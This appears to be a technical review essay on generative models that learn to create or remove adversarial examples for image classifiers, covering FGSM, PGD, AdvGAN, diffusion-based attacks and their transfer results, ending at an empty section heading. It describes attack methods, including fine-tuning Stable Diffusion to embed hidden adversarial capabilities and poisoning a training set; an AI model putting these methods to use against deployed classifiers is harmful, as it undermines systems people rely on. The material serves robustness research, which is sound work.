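# Generative models that map between clean and adversarial inputs, and whether they yield a general model of attacks

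## What would count as a general model of attacks?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, or made from scratch, so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong answer where a person would not. Most research concerns image classifiers, neural networks that assign a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reprints the field's best-known picture, which shows a photograph of a panda that a network labels correctly. The same network labels the photograph a gibbon after a change to the pixels about as small as an 8-bit image file can record. The problem predates deep learning. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2020) traces it to 2004, when researchers got spam past linear filters by editing the e-mails. The term "adversarial example" came about ten years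 later, with work on deep networks.

The usual attack algorithms solve a new optimisation problem for every image. Several groups have instead trained generative models, networks that produce new data, to turn clean inputs into adversarial ones in a single pass, or to turn adversarial inputs back into clean ones. Some describe the result as a learned relation between two distributions. For example, *DTA* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) proposes a statistical mapping from clean images to their adversarial counterparts, and claims that it carries over to other classifiers and datasets. In claims like this one, "general" can refer to results that differ greatly in difficulty, so its different senses need to be defined.

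### Budgets and the standard attacks

Let x be a clean input, x′ the adversarial example made from it, and δ = x′ − x the perturbation. Attackers want δ to be small, and *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes the three usual measures of its size. The L0 distance counts the altered pixels. The L2 distance is the Euclidean distance, which can stay small when many pixels each change a little. The L∞ distance is the largest change to any single pixel. The perturbation budget ε is the largest distance allowed, so an L∞ budget lets every pixel change by up to ε. Typical L∞ budgets are 8 or 16 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255. On a scale of 0 to 1, a budget of 8 becomes 8/255, or about 0.031. Carlini and Wagner concede that none of the three distances matches human perception exactly.

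Within a budget, an attack looks for the δ that most increases the classifier's loss J(x, y), the number that training tried to make small for an image x with true label y. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced, does this in one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x, y))

The gradient ∇ₓ J gives the direction of change in each pixel that raises the loss, and the method moves every pixel by ε in that direction. If the loss were linear in the pixels, no other perturbation within the budget would raise it more. Goodfellow and colleagues used the same linear approximation to explain why such small changes are enough. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, the perturbation shifts the output by εmn, which grows with the number of pixels even though no pixel moves by more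 than ε.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient at each:

xₜ₊₁ = Π[ xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ J(xₜ, y)) ]

Here Π moves any point that has left the budget back to the nearest point inside it. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) presents an early form, the basic iterative method (BIM), which starts at the clean image. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) instead runs PGD repeatedly from random points inside the budget. The methods are so similar that the software library in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) implements BIM as PGD with an L∞ budget and no random start.

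Three other attacks recur in this literature. The Carlini-Wagner attack looks for the smallest perturbation that works, with no fixed budget. It minimises ‖δ‖ + c · g(x + δ), where g is zero or negative exactly when the classifier makes the desired error and c sets the relative weight of the two terms. *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) moves pixels instead of changing their colours, searching for a smooth field of small displacements that fools the classifier. *Functional Adversarial Attacks* (Laidlaw and Feizi, 2019) recolours the image by applying one function to every pixel's colour, so all pixels of a given red become the same new red.

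Kurakin and colleagues warn that none of their attack methods guarantees a misclassification, though they call all the outputs adversarial images. If the training data includes failed attacks, a generator learns what the attack algorithm does, which is not quite the same as learning what fools the classifier.

### What the attacker can see

All the formulas above use gradients, which require access to the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the target classifier's architecture and parameters. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs, which may be a score for every class or, in the harder "hard-label" setting, only the predicted class.

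Black-box attackers cannot compute the target's gradients, but they can craft adversarial examples on a surrogate model they can inspect and send them to the target. This can work because adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that an input that fools one network also fools another. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) divides transfer attacks into optimisation-based ones, which compute a new perturbation for each image, and generation-based ones, which train a generative model to produce perturbations. A generator can therefore have white-box access to a surrogate during training and no access to the classifier it later attacks.

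### The kinds of generative model

A variational autoencoder (VAE) consists of an encoder network, which turns an image into a probability distribution over short codes, and a decoder network, which turns a code back into an image. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises the encoder when its distributions differ from a standard Gaussian. After training, the decoder can turn a random code drawn from that Gaussian into a plausible image. If both networks also receive a clean image, the code only has to specify which perturbation to apply to it.

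A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains a discriminator to tell real data from a generator's output, and trains the generator to produce output that the discriminator classifies as real. "Adversarial" refers to this contest, not to adversarial examples. When researchers use a GAN for attacks, they usually feed the generator a clean image and add a loss that rewards it for fooling a classifier.

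A normalizing flow is a chain of invertible functions that turns Gaussian noise z into data. Because every step can run backwards, the model gives an exact probability for any data point:

log p(x) = log p(z) + log |det(∂z/∂x)|

The last term corrects for how much the chain stretches or squeezes space around the point. Training raises this probability on the observed data. In a conditional flow, each step also takes a second input, which *DTA* derives from the clean image. Drawing many values of z for one image yields a batch of candidate attacks.

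A diffusion model learns to predict the Gaussian noise added to training images in varying amounts. It generates an image by starting from pure noise and removing it in small steps. A diffusion model trained only on clean images can also clean a suspect input, which is called purification. The defender adds enough noise to mask a small perturbation, then uses the model to remove both.

Image translation is the task of turning one kind of picture into another, such as a sketch into a photograph. Paired translation trains a network on matched examples and penalises output that differs from the known partner. Unpaired translation starts with two unmatched collections and typically trains one network in each direction, with a discriminator for each collection and a "cycle" penalty when a round trip fails to return the original picture. Adversarial data is already paired, since running an attack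 on x produces its partner x′. The distinction still matters because many mappings can turn one collection into the other, so matching the collections as wholes does not determine which adversarial example belongs to which clean image.

### The attack distribution

PGD with random starts gives different answers on different runs. When Mądry and colleagues restarted it many times around the same image, the end points had very similar losses but lay about as far apart as random points in the budget would. One image and one attack therefore yield a distribution of adversarial examples, written

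p(x′ | x, A, f)

where A is the attack algorithm and f the classifier. For an attack with no randomness, such as FGSM, the distribution shrinks to a single point.

A toy case shows why A and f belong in the formula. The input has two features, x = (1, 1), and a linear classifier outputs "yes" when 3x₁ + x₂ is positive. FGSM with ε = 1.1 subtracts 1.1 from both features and reaches (−0.1, −0.1), where the output is "no". An attack designed to minimize the L2 change, such as Carlini-Wagner, crosses the boundary at (−0.2, 0.6) and stops just past it. The two adversarial examples differ only because the algorithms do. If the classifier instead tests whether 3x₁ − x₂ is positive, FGSM lowers the first feature and raises the second, reaching (−0.1, 2.1), which the original classifier still classifies correctly. The FGSM example for the original classifier does fool the new one, so adversarial examples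 can transfer from one classifier to another without transferring back.

Published methods differ in how much of this dependence they keep. In *Boosting Black-Box Attack with Partially Transferred Conditional Adversarial Distribution*, Feng, Wu and colleagues (2020) model the distribution of perturbations given a clean image. They use the classifier to define this distribution, making a perturbation more probable the lower its "adversarial loss", which reaches zero when the perturbation fools the classifier. They argue that the distribution depends on the classifier's architecture and training images but not on the names of the classes, so they transfer only some of the fitted parameters and relearn the rest by querying the target. *AdvFlow* (2020) starts from a flow trained on clean images and adjusts it against the classifier under attack. The resulting distribution is close to the clean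 one, but its samples are likely to be adversarial. Liu and colleagues keep the least dependence, suggesting that all adversarial examples could follow one distribution because different networks learn from the same fixed data and so all miss whatever that data leaves out.

That is a hypothesis about the world, and the notation does not make it true. A model of p(x′ | x) with no A or f in it is an average over attacks and classifiers:

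p(x′ | x) = Σ p(A, f) · p(x′ | x, A, f)

Whoever assembles the training set determines the weights p(A, f). An attack that nobody ran has weight zero, and the hardest thing to establish about these models is whether a fitted model can cover such an attack anyway.

The reverse mapping, from adversarial inputs back to clean ones, also depends on A and f. By Bayes' rule, the probability that x was the original input, given x′, is proportional to p(x′ | x, A, f) · p(x). A restorer, meaning a network that learns this mapping from attacked images, learns something about both the attacks in its training set and clean images. Purification relies on p(x), with at most a generic assumption that perturbations are small. If a restorer works on an unfamiliar attack, the reason may be what it learned about clean images.

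### Four tests of generality

The least demanding test uses new images. The researcher trains the generator on part of a dataset, then measures its success on the rest against the same classifier. A generator that fails has memorised its training set.

A test on new classifiers uses images from the same source but changes the classifier f. How much it shows depends on how different the new classifier is. Feng and colleagues distinguish a "closed-set" setting, where the attacker knows the target's training data, from an "open-set" one, where both the training images and the classes may differ. The result also depends on the measure used. Gu and colleagues define the fooling rate as the share of examples that fool the target among those that already fool the surrogate. Suppose 500 of 1,000 attacked images fool the surrogate, and 400 of those, and no others, fool the target. The fooling rate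 is then 80%, while the attack success rate, counted over all attacked inputs, is 40%.

Testing a generator on a new dataset changes the kind of images and usually also the classifier, since a new one is trained on those images, so a failure could come from either change. Success is also ambiguous, because a generator could fool classifiers on new images, and perhaps on new datasets, while ignoring its input. It could do this by learning a universal perturbation, a single fixed pattern that fools a classifier on most images. Gu and colleagues describe one trained attack whose perturbations converged to a pattern independent of the input after optimisation over many images. A fair test would compare the generator against a single fixed pattern with the same perturbation budget.

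The most demanding test uses attack families that were withheld entirely from training, where a family is a group of attacks that share a rule for what may be changed. Laidlaw and Feizi make this idea precise by treating a threat model as a function that takes a clean input and returns the set of altered inputs the attacker may use. FGSM and PGD with the same L∞ budget search the same set, though PGD searches it better, so moving from FGSM to PGD introduces a new algorithm within a family. Laidlaw and Feizi also class Carlini-Wagner, and even attacks that use no gradients, as "additive", because all of them add a separate bounded number to each pixel. Changing the norm or ε does alter the set, and is a somewhat harder test than changing the algorithm, but the rule is still bounded pixel noise.

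Any spatial distortion can be written as pixel noise, since any two images of equal size differ by some δ, but most spatially distorted images lie far outside the set that a small noise budget allows. Xiao and colleagues observe that shifting a picture by one pixel is imperceptible to a person but produces a large L2 distance. The training data of a model trained on noise attacks include none of the images outside that set. Combining attack families can also produce new attacks. Laidlaw and Feizi prove that small separate changes to each pixel, applied together with a larger uniform brightening or darkening, produce images that neither kind of change can produce alone within its own limit.

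Mądry and colleagues call PGD a "universal" adversary among methods that rely on gradients, and conjecture that a network robust to PGD will resist other gradient-based attacks. Their claim covers different algorithms that search the same set of allowed perturbations, which they fix in advance. They use L∞ noise in their experiments and leave richer notions of similarity to future work.

The four tests get progressively harder, but passing one does not guarantee passing the earlier ones. A generator could in principle produce spatial distortions that were absent from its training data and still fail against every classifier except the one it was trained on. Papers therefore need to report results for each test separately.

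Producing an unseen attack and defending against one are also different tasks. The training objective of Mądry and colleagues includes both. An inner search finds the perturbation that raises the loss most, and an outer search finds the classifier parameters that keep this worst loss low. A generator produces an unseen attack if its outputs follow a rule absent from its training data and fool the target, so researchers must check the rule and measure the attack success rate. A defence succeeds if the classifier still answers correctly under the new attack, which researchers measure as robust accuracy. A purifier might remove a distortion that no generator in the study could produce, and a generator might produce a distortion that its developers don't know how to defend against.

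## How can a generator learn to attack from a classifier's errors?

A generator can learn to attack without any adversarial examples in its training data. The researcher feeds the generator's output into a classifier with fixed weights and trains the generator to make the classifier err. As in FGSM and PGD, the gradient passes through the classifier, but here it updates the generator's weights, which are then used for every image. Generators trained on stored attacks learn instead from the attack algorithm that produced them.

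### Adversarial Transformation Networks

Baluja and Fischer (2017), in *Adversarial Transformation Networks*, trained a network g that takes an image x and returns an altered version, which the classifier f should assign to a chosen wrong class t. Training minimises

β · L₂(g(x), x) + L₂(f(g(x)), r(f(x), t))

The first term, weighted by β, penalizes differences between the altered image and the original but doesn't cap their size. The second compares the classifier's output on the altered image with a modified copy of its output on the clean one. The function r makes this copy by raising the score of class t to 1.5 times the highest score, keeping the other classes in their original order and rescaling the scores to sum to one. If t is 7, the classifier should therefore label an altered picture of a 3 as "7", with "3" a close second. Baluja and Fischer chose this goal because it requires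 only small changes to the image.

They first attacked classifiers for MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, with one generator for each target digit. Lowering β from 0.010 to 0.001 raised one design's average success rate from 66.6% to 91.4%, but the digits looked less like the originals.

The attacks transferred poorly. Generators that succeeded on 82.5% of images against the classifier they were trained to attack succeeded on only 7.7% to 28.9% against four others. The rate was only 15.7% even for one of the four that differed from the original just in its random starting weights. These rates count only images assigned to the chosen class, so they leave out other misclassifications. Baluja and Fischer nevertheless concluded that the transformations were tied to the network in the loss. When they put three classifiers in the loss, success against the two left out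 rose from 15.7% to 34.7% and from 28.9% to 64.1%.

They also attacked a classifier for ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. The generators that produced only a perturbation, rather than a whole new image, added roughly the same perturbation to every photograph. One generator with "soccer ball" as its target class drew a faint soccer ball over all of them.

### AdvGAN

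AdvGAN adds a discriminator. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks*, a paper with the same lead author as the spatial attack described earlier, train it as follows. The generator G turns a clean image x into a perturbation G(x), which they add to the image. The discriminator D then tries to tell the sum from real images of the original class:

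L_GAN = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(x + G(x)))]

where E is an average over clean images. The sum also goes to the target classifier f, whose loss ℓ measures how far its answer is from the attacker's chosen class t:

L_adv = E[ℓ(f(x + G(x)), t)]

A hinge penalty limits the perturbation's size:

L_hinge = E[max(0, ‖G(x)‖₂ − c)]

With c = 2, a perturbation of L2 size 1.5 costs nothing and one of size 2.6 costs 0.6. The full objective is

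L = L_adv + α · L_GAN + β · L_hinge

Training adjusts the generator's weights to lower L and the discriminator's weights to raise it. The coefficients α and β set the balance between fooling the classifier, making the adversarial input look real and keeping the perturbation small.

Xiao and colleagues tested the contribution of each part of their objective on MNIST, with an L∞ limit of 0.3 on a scale of 0 to 1. The full objective reached 98.3% success. Success fell to 91.1% without the discriminator, and to 86.2% with a plain size penalty in place of the hinge, a version much like Baluja and Fischer's loss. On 100 ImageNet-style photographs, with a limit of only 0.01, every attack on the classifier Inception-v3 succeeded. Crowd workers who compared these images with the originals picked the altered one as more realistic 49.4% of the time, about the 50% expected from guessing.

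When the attacker can't compute the target's gradients, AdvGAN needs a surrogate. Xiao and colleagues trained one by distillation, fitting a local network to reproduce the target's outputs. A surrogate fitted once, on clean images, worked poorly. Attack success ranged from 30.7% to 87.3% on MNIST, with the highest rate against the one target that shared the surrogate's architecture. It was 10.3% and 13.3% against two networks for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Such a surrogate may disagree with the target on the generator's outputs, which differ from clean images in ways that affect a classifier. The researchers therefore repeatedly updated the generator, queried the target on the generator's latest outputs and refitted the surrogate to the answers. That raised success to between 90.1% and 94.0% on MNIST, and to 78.5% and 81.8% on CIFAR-10.

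Adversarial training, in which a classifier learns from adversarial examples with their correct labels, stopped most of these attacks. Xiao and colleagues trained generators against undefended classifiers and tested their outputs on adversarially trained versions. Success rates fell to 5.6–18.7% on MNIST and 13.9–29.5% on CIFAR-10, which were still higher than those of FGSM and an optimisation-based attack in all but one comparison. Because the attacker did not know about the defence, the test shows little about how well the defended classifiers would resist an attacker who did.

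The paper's abstract also reports that AdvGAN won a public contest to attack a defended MNIST classifier "with 92.76% accuracy". That figure is the classifier's accuracy under attack, so the winning black-box attack caused errors on 7.24% of images. With access to the model's weights, AdvGAN caused errors on 11.07%, compared with 6.34% for the better of two PGD attacks.

### One pattern for every image

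The repeated soccer ball suggests that a generator may not need to look at its input at all. Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues, in *Generative Adversarial Perturbations*, made that an explicit option. To build a universal perturbation, they feed the generator one fixed pattern of random noise Z and multiply its output by

min(1, ε / ‖G(Z)‖)

The method shrinks any generator output that exceeds the perturbation budget and leaves other outputs unchanged, so the limit is strict, unlike AdvGAN's hinge loss. It adds the resulting perturbation to many training images and adjusts the generator until the classifier errs on most of them. For perturbations that depend on the image, the same network takes the image as input instead of noise. Adding a discriminator loss in the universal setting gave worse results, so AdvGAN's gain from its discriminator may not carry over to other designs.

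Their "fooling rate" is the share of images whose predicted label changes, a different quantity from the transfer rate of the same name in the survey by Gu and colleagues. With an L∞ budget of 10 on the 0 to 255 scale, the comparison between the two modes is revealing:

| Target classifier | One universal pattern | Image-dependent perturbations |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 83.7% | 80.8% |
| VGG19 | 80.1% | 84.1% |
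| Inception-v3 | 82.7% | 98.3% |

On the two VGG networks, tailoring the perturbation to each image worked about as well as adding the same universal perturbation to every image, and on VGG16 the universal perturbation did slightly better. A high success rate on new images is therefore weak evidence that a generator has learned how adversarial examples depend on clean ones. The evidence is stronger when the attacker wants a particular wrong class. Against Inception-v3, with ten randomly chosen target classes, image-dependent perturbations produced the chosen class 89.1% of the time on average, compared with 52.0% for universal ones.

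Transfer depended heavily on which network was in the loss. With an L2 budget of 2,000, a universal pattern made for VGG16 fooled VGG19 on 89.6% of images and ResNet152, a much deeper network with a different design, on 52.2%. A pattern made for ResNet152 fooled VGG16 on only 31.9%. Training against both VGG networks raised the rate on ResNet152 to 54.1%. This gain was much smaller than Baluja and Fischer got from adding classifiers, perhaps because the two VGG networks are so alike. Poursaeed and colleagues report no tests against defended classifiers.

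### Training an attack and a defence in turn

Nguyen, Wang and Sinha (2017), in *A Learning and Masking Approach to Secure Learning*, trained one network to attack and another to undo attacks. The attack learning network turns x into x′ and minimises

α · ‖x − x′‖₂ − ‖y − C(x′)‖₁

where C(x′) is the classifier's vector of class probabilities and y is a vector with a 1 for the true class. The second term rewards any error, so the attacker need not choose a target. On MNIST the attack cut the classifier's accuracy from 99.45% to 1.65%, and on CIFAR-10 from 84.59% to 6.16%. The Carlini-Wagner attack did more damage on both with smaller changes, and on CIFAR-10 its average perturbation was about fourteen times smaller.

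The defence learning network sits in front of the classifier and is trained to map attacked images back to clean ones. Its loss rewards outputs that are close to the original image and that the classifier labels correctly. After training on FGSM examples, it restored accuracy to 88.5% on FGSM images made to attack the classifier alone. When Nguyen and colleagues ran FGSM again on the defence and classifier together, accuracy fell to 13.75%. With Carlini-Wagner in place of FGSM, the corresponding accuracies were 95.42% and 0.14%.

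They responded by retraining the defence in rounds, each time attacking the current system and adding the new adversarial examples to all the earlier ones. Accuracy under a fresh FGSM attack rose from 0.72% to 56.57% over five rounds. They limited each round to 24 hours, and on CIFAR-10 the computation became prohibitive within two rounds. Accuracy under the Carlini-Wagner attack improved much more slowly, which they attributed to its tiny perturbations, since each round reveals only a small part of the region where the classifier errs.

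Nguyen and colleagues present this as a defence that can adapt to any attack, and they prove that errors shrink from round to round if the network retains everything it learned earlier. Their experiment supports a narrower claim, because the "new" attack in each round is the same algorithm run against the updated system, and they never retrained the defence against their own attack network.

*Machine vs Machine* (2017) tests a learned attack against classifiers trained to resist gradient-based attacks. The classifiers resisted FGSM, but an attack network still raised their error above about 90% at perturbation sizes of 0.2 and up. The paper concludes that learned attacks form a different class from gradient-based ones. Another possible explanation is that the classifiers were hardened with FGSM, a one-step method, and the attack network may have searched more thoroughly for the same sort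 of perturbation.

### How well recent generators transfer

Most later generators train to disturb an intermediate layer of a surrogate classifier rather than its final output, on the theory that different networks have more in common there. Nakka and Alahi (2025), in *NAT*, found that two such generators, LTP and BIA, drew nearly the same circular texture on every image when trained against the surrogate VGG16. In the attacked layer, LTP left 424 of 512 channels largely unaffected, and the channels it disturbed most all responded to similar circular patterns. Such an attack works on another classifier only to the extent that that classifier also relies on circular textures.

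Nakka and Alahi instead train a separate generator for each channel. They trained all 512 briefly, ranked them by their success against a second network, and fully trained the best 40. They then tested on 41 ImageNet classifiers with a budget of 10 out of 255. Convolutional networks, such as VGG16, slide small filters across the image. The top generator's average fooling rate on 16 of these networks was 84.0%, compared with 71.5% for LTP. Vision transformers, which split the image into patches and compare them with one another, were much harder to fool. The average over seven of them was 25.0%, compared with 18.9% for the best earlier generator. When Nakka and Alahi attacked each image with ten generators and counted any success, the transformer average rose to 44.9%.

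Wang, Ge and colleagues (*Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, 2026) ran seven generators on the same 1,000 images with a larger budget of 16 out of 255. GE-AdvGAN descends from AdvGAN. The last column averages results across all thirteen test systems, five of which are defences. The table includes FGSM for comparison.

| Attack | MobileNet-v2 (convolutional) | ViT (transformer) | Adversarially trained | Average |
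|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTP | 98.4% | 53.5% | 41.1% | 75.1% |
| CDTP | 98.4% | 38.3% | 42.1% | 69.6% |
| DSVA | 90.5% | 56.3% | 42.5% | 58.5% |
| GE-AdvGAN | 90.3% | 18.1% | 41.2% | 52.2% |
| DiffAttack | 51.3% | 30.7% | 45.7% | 48.2% |
| ADA | 80.6% | 18.1% | 38.4% | 44.1% |
| FAP | 63.5% | 16.0% | 41.8% | 42.9% |
| FGSM | 48.2% | 11.9% | 40.0% | 30.3% |

Transfer between convolutional networks has improved a great deal since 2017, and LTP and DSVA now fool this transformer more than half the time. The averages need some care, because they can include the classifier used in a generator's loss. Several generators scored lower on ResNet-50, the benchmark's default surrogate, than on other networks, so they may have been trained against a different classifier.

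Against the adversarially trained model, every generator scores within six points of plain FGSM. The benchmark counts any wrong answer as a success, even on images the model would have got wrong without an attack, so much of that 40% success rate may be ordinary error. Generators also aren't the strongest transfer attacks. DRA, a method in the same benchmark that fine-tunes its surrogate and then attacks each image separately, averaged 86.4% and reached 70.8% against the adversarially trained model.

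### Is it "the distribution of adversarial examples"?

The boldest claim for this kind of training is in *AT-GAN* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2019), an earlier paper by the benchmark's lead author. It set out to learn "the distribution of adversarial examples" and sample from it without starting from a clean image. The method first trains an ordinary GAN to turn noise z and a class label y into a realistic image of that class. It then copies the GAN's generator and trains the copy with a loss that rewards images the target classifier gets wrong and penalises their distance from the images the original generator makes from the same z and y.

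The attack was very effective when the attacker had full access to the target. On four MNIST classifiers defended with PGD-style adversarial training, AT-GAN succeeded between 90.0% and 99.7% of the time, while PGD ranged from 5.9% to 81.1%. However, PGD was held to a fixed perturbation budget, the kind of attack adversarial training prepares a classifier for, while AT-GAN had no budget. Transfer to other classifiers was modest. AT-GAN images made for one MNIST classifier fooled an undefended second classifier 65.3% of the time, compared with 97.5% for PGD images, and fooled a defended one between 17.2% and 27.9% of the time.

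Wang and colleagues support the claim about distributions with two theorems. The first is that the copy's distribution converges with the original generator's if their images stay close enough, and the second is that an ideally trained original generator matches the real data. Together they would make AT-GAN's output distribution nearly the same as that of ordinary images, not that of adversarial examples. This also can't be true of a working attack. One undefended MNIST classifier errs on 0.9% of real test images and 98.7% of AT-GAN's. The total variation distance between two distributions, which runs from 0 for identical to 1 for no overlap, is at least the difference between the probabilities they give any event, so here it is at least 0.978. The first proof wrongly treats small distances between images as small differences between probability densities, when a tiny shift can move every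 image to where real images almost never occur.

These losses also don't reward a generator for finding many different perturbations. Restarts of PGD reach many widely separated perturbations of the same image, but AdvGAN returns only one. A generator can minimize L_adv by exploiting the same weakness every time, which is how LTP could do so well with a single texture. In the notation p(x′ | x, A, f), the trained generator is a new attack algorithm A, fitted to the classifier f used in its loss. Its outputs exploit a sample of that classifier's weaknesses, some of which other classifiers share.

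The size term also limits what the generator can learn. Shifting an image by one pixel produces a large L2 distance, so AdvGAN's hinge penalises it and the rescaling in Generative Adversarial Perturbations usually rules it out. AT-GAN is less restrictive, but its second term still penalises pixel distance. Training such a generator to produce spatial distortions or recolouring would require a new loss. None of these experiments tested whether training under one constraint helps with attacks under another.

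## Can a generator learn to attack from examples of attacks?

Researchers can also leave the classifier out of the loss. They run an ordinary attack many times, store the resulting adversarial examples and train a generative model to imitate them. The loss measures only how closely the model reproduces the stored examples. If its outputs fool a classifier, the model must have reproduced whatever makes the examples work, even though that may be a change of a few brightness levels per pixel.

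### A diffusion model trained on attacked digits

Beerens, Higham and Higham (2024), in *Deceptive Diffusion*, ran the simplest version of this experiment. They trained a small convolutional classifier on MNIST, with 99.02% test accuracy, and then attacked all 60,000 training images with a form of PGD. The attack could change each image by an L2 distance of at most 2, with pixel brightness scaled from 0 to 1, and any wrong label counted as a success. They kept the 51,918 images (86.5%) on which the attack succeeded, with their original labels. Discarding the failures avoided the problem that Kurakin and colleagues warned about.

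They then trained a diffusion model on these digits. The loss is the error in predicting the added noise n from the noisy attacked image x′ₜ, the noise level t and the label y:

L = E‖n − n̂(x′ₜ, t, y)‖²

The network receives a label instead of a clean image. Given the label 3, it generates a new picture of a 3 that has no clean counterpart, so the idea of a perturbation no longer applies.

Beerens and colleagues trained a generative model on attacked images of digits, all of which had fooled the classifier, and then used it to generate 100 images of each digit. The classifier gave 93.6% of the generated images a label other than the requested one, compared with 0.5% for a control model of the same design trained on clean digits.

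The errors also resembled those of the original attack. For each digit, Beerens and colleagues recorded how often the classifier chose each label, first for the PGD images and then for the generated ones. The correlation between the two sets of frequencies ranged from 0.79 to 0.98, depending on the digit. The training data did not include the wrong class each attack had produced, so the model must have learned these tendencies from the pixels.

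"Misclassified" here means only that the classifier's label differs from the requested one, so if the model had drawn a 4 when asked for a 9, that would count as a success. The control makes bad drawing an unlikely explanation for most of the errors, but Beerens and colleagues don't report having people label the images. They measured image quality and found that the generated images were about as far from clean digits as the PGD images were. However, they computed that distance from the internal features of the classifier under attack, and the attack distorts those features.

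Beerens and colleagues also trained models on mixtures, replacing 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the clean digits with their attacked versions. The classifier's accuracy on the generated images fell roughly in proportion to the share replaced. They conclude that anyone who can secretly alter a fifth of a training set can make about a fifth of the model's output misleading.

The outputs of models trained on the mixtures closely followed the weights in the training data, as expected of a model with no attack in its formula. With no attacked digits in the data, almost no outputs fooled the classifier, and the error rate rose with the share of attacked digits. This is consistent with a model that copies the proportions of its training set, and it gives no reason to expect a second kind of attack in the output when the data contain only the first.

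Beerens and colleagues used one dataset, one attack and one classifier. Every generated digit is new, so the experiment passes a version of the new-images test, but they did not run any of the harder tests. They suggest the method could supply data for adversarial training, and also leave that to future work.

Two of the three authors, Beerens and Higham (2025), trained a generator without stored examples of attacks in a follow-up, *Embedding Hidden Adversarial Capabilities in Pre-Trained Diffusion Models*. They point out that training a large diffusion model from scratch on attacked images is very expensive. They instead fine-tuned Stable Diffusion v2, a public text-to-image model, with a loss that rewards a classifier's errors. To protect image quality, they kept the model's weights within a fixed distance of the originals.

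A separate copy of the generator was fine-tuned for each of ten ImageNet classes. The classifier's accuracy on generated pictures of a tench, a kind of fish, fell from 90% to 3%, and on English springer spaniels from 98% to 28%. For the other eight classes, it fell by 2 to 22 percentage points. The damage mostly stayed within the chosen class, so these attacks are far from general. The copy tuned on the tench still produced spaniels that the classifier recognised 98% of the time.

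### Learning from matched pairs

Testing whether an imitator's outputs also work on other classifiers and other images takes a larger experiment. *Boosting Black-box Attack to Deep Neural Networks with Conditional Diffusion Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) reports the most extensive one. It shares its lead authors with *DTA* and starts from the same idea, that clean images and their adversarial counterparts follow two neighbouring distributions which a suitable model can convert into each other.

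Their method, CDMA, has three stages. They first ran white-box attacks such as PGD against three surrogates (VGG-13, ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121) and stored each adversarial example with its clean partner. They then trained a diffusion model with nearly the same loss as the one for digits, except that the clean image x replaces the label:

L = E‖n − n̂(x′ₜ, t, x)‖²

To attack a new image, they generate a picture x̂ with x as the guide and clip it:

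x′ = clip( clip(x̂, x − ε, x + ε), 0, 1 )

The inner clip keeps every pixel within ε of its clean value, and the outer clip keeps its brightness in the valid range. The attacker then submits x′ to the target classifier. If the target still classifies it correctly, the attacker draws another sample, up to 1,000 times. The attacker uses the target's answers only to decide when to stop, never to update the model.

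The training data combine attacks on three surrogates, so a model that fits them well should approximate a mixture of the three attack distributions. One draw might resemble an attack on VGG-13 and the next an attack on DenseNet-121. This would explain why drawing another sample helps. AdvGAN returns only one output per image, so it can't benefit from further queries. In a direct comparison, AdvGAN sometimes did better than CDMA at first, but CDMA's success rate kept rising with more queries.

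### Unseen classifiers

Liu and colleagues tested CDMA on four networks they had not used to make the training data: VGG-19, Inception-v3, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-169. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 16/255, it fooled each network on between 99.5% and 99.7% of 1,000 test images. It needed an average of 1.6 to 5.3 queries, depending on the network, and a median of one. CDMA's advantage over other attacks is mainly that it needs fewer queries. The best competitor, GFCS, which follows the gradients of surrogate models, came within 1.3 percentage points of CDMA's success rate on every network but needed 9 to 28 queries on average. When the budget was halved to 8/255, CDMA's success rate fell to between 94% and 97%.

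According to the abstract, more than 99% of targeted attacks on CIFAR-10, where the attacker wants one particular wrong class, also succeed. But the success rates in the detailed results range from 91.7% to 95.5%.

Repeated sampling accounts for part of the 99%. If each draw independently had an 80% chance of fooling the target, three draws would succeed at least once on 99.2% of images. The model's success without feedback is a better measure of what it learned about unfamiliar classifiers. Liu and colleagues also tested this, drawing one sample per image without consulting any target. On CIFAR-10, more than 80% of the samples fooled the targets on average. The average was above 60% on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200.

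In another test they first found examples that fooled ResNet-50 and then sent the same images to the other three networks:

| Dataset and budget | VGG-19 | Inception-v3 | DenseNet-169 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 82.4% | 76.1% | 87.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 98.1% | 95.2% | 98.5% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 71.7% | 61.0% | 68.6% |
| CIFAR-100, 16/255 | 89.6% | 82.1% | 87.7% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 8/255 | 76.4% | 68.2% | 86.5% |
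| Tiny-ImageNet, 16/255 | 90.3% | 84.3% | 95.8% |

None of the nine competing attacks transferred as well. The attack did worst on Inception-v3 in every row, which is the only one of the three with no closely related network among the surrogates. The attack probably transfers better between related networks, but many of the competing attacks also did worst on Inception-v3, so that network may just be harder to fool.

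These results on new classifiers are strong, but Liu and colleagues never report how well the stored white-box examples transfer without the diffusion model. If PGD examples made on the three surrogates already fooled 80% of the targets, the model would have learned to reproduce transferable examples quickly, which is useful but adds no generality. Comparisons with the competing attacks don't settle this, because most of those attacks search for a perturbation that fits one target and aren't designed to transfer.

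### Unseen datasets

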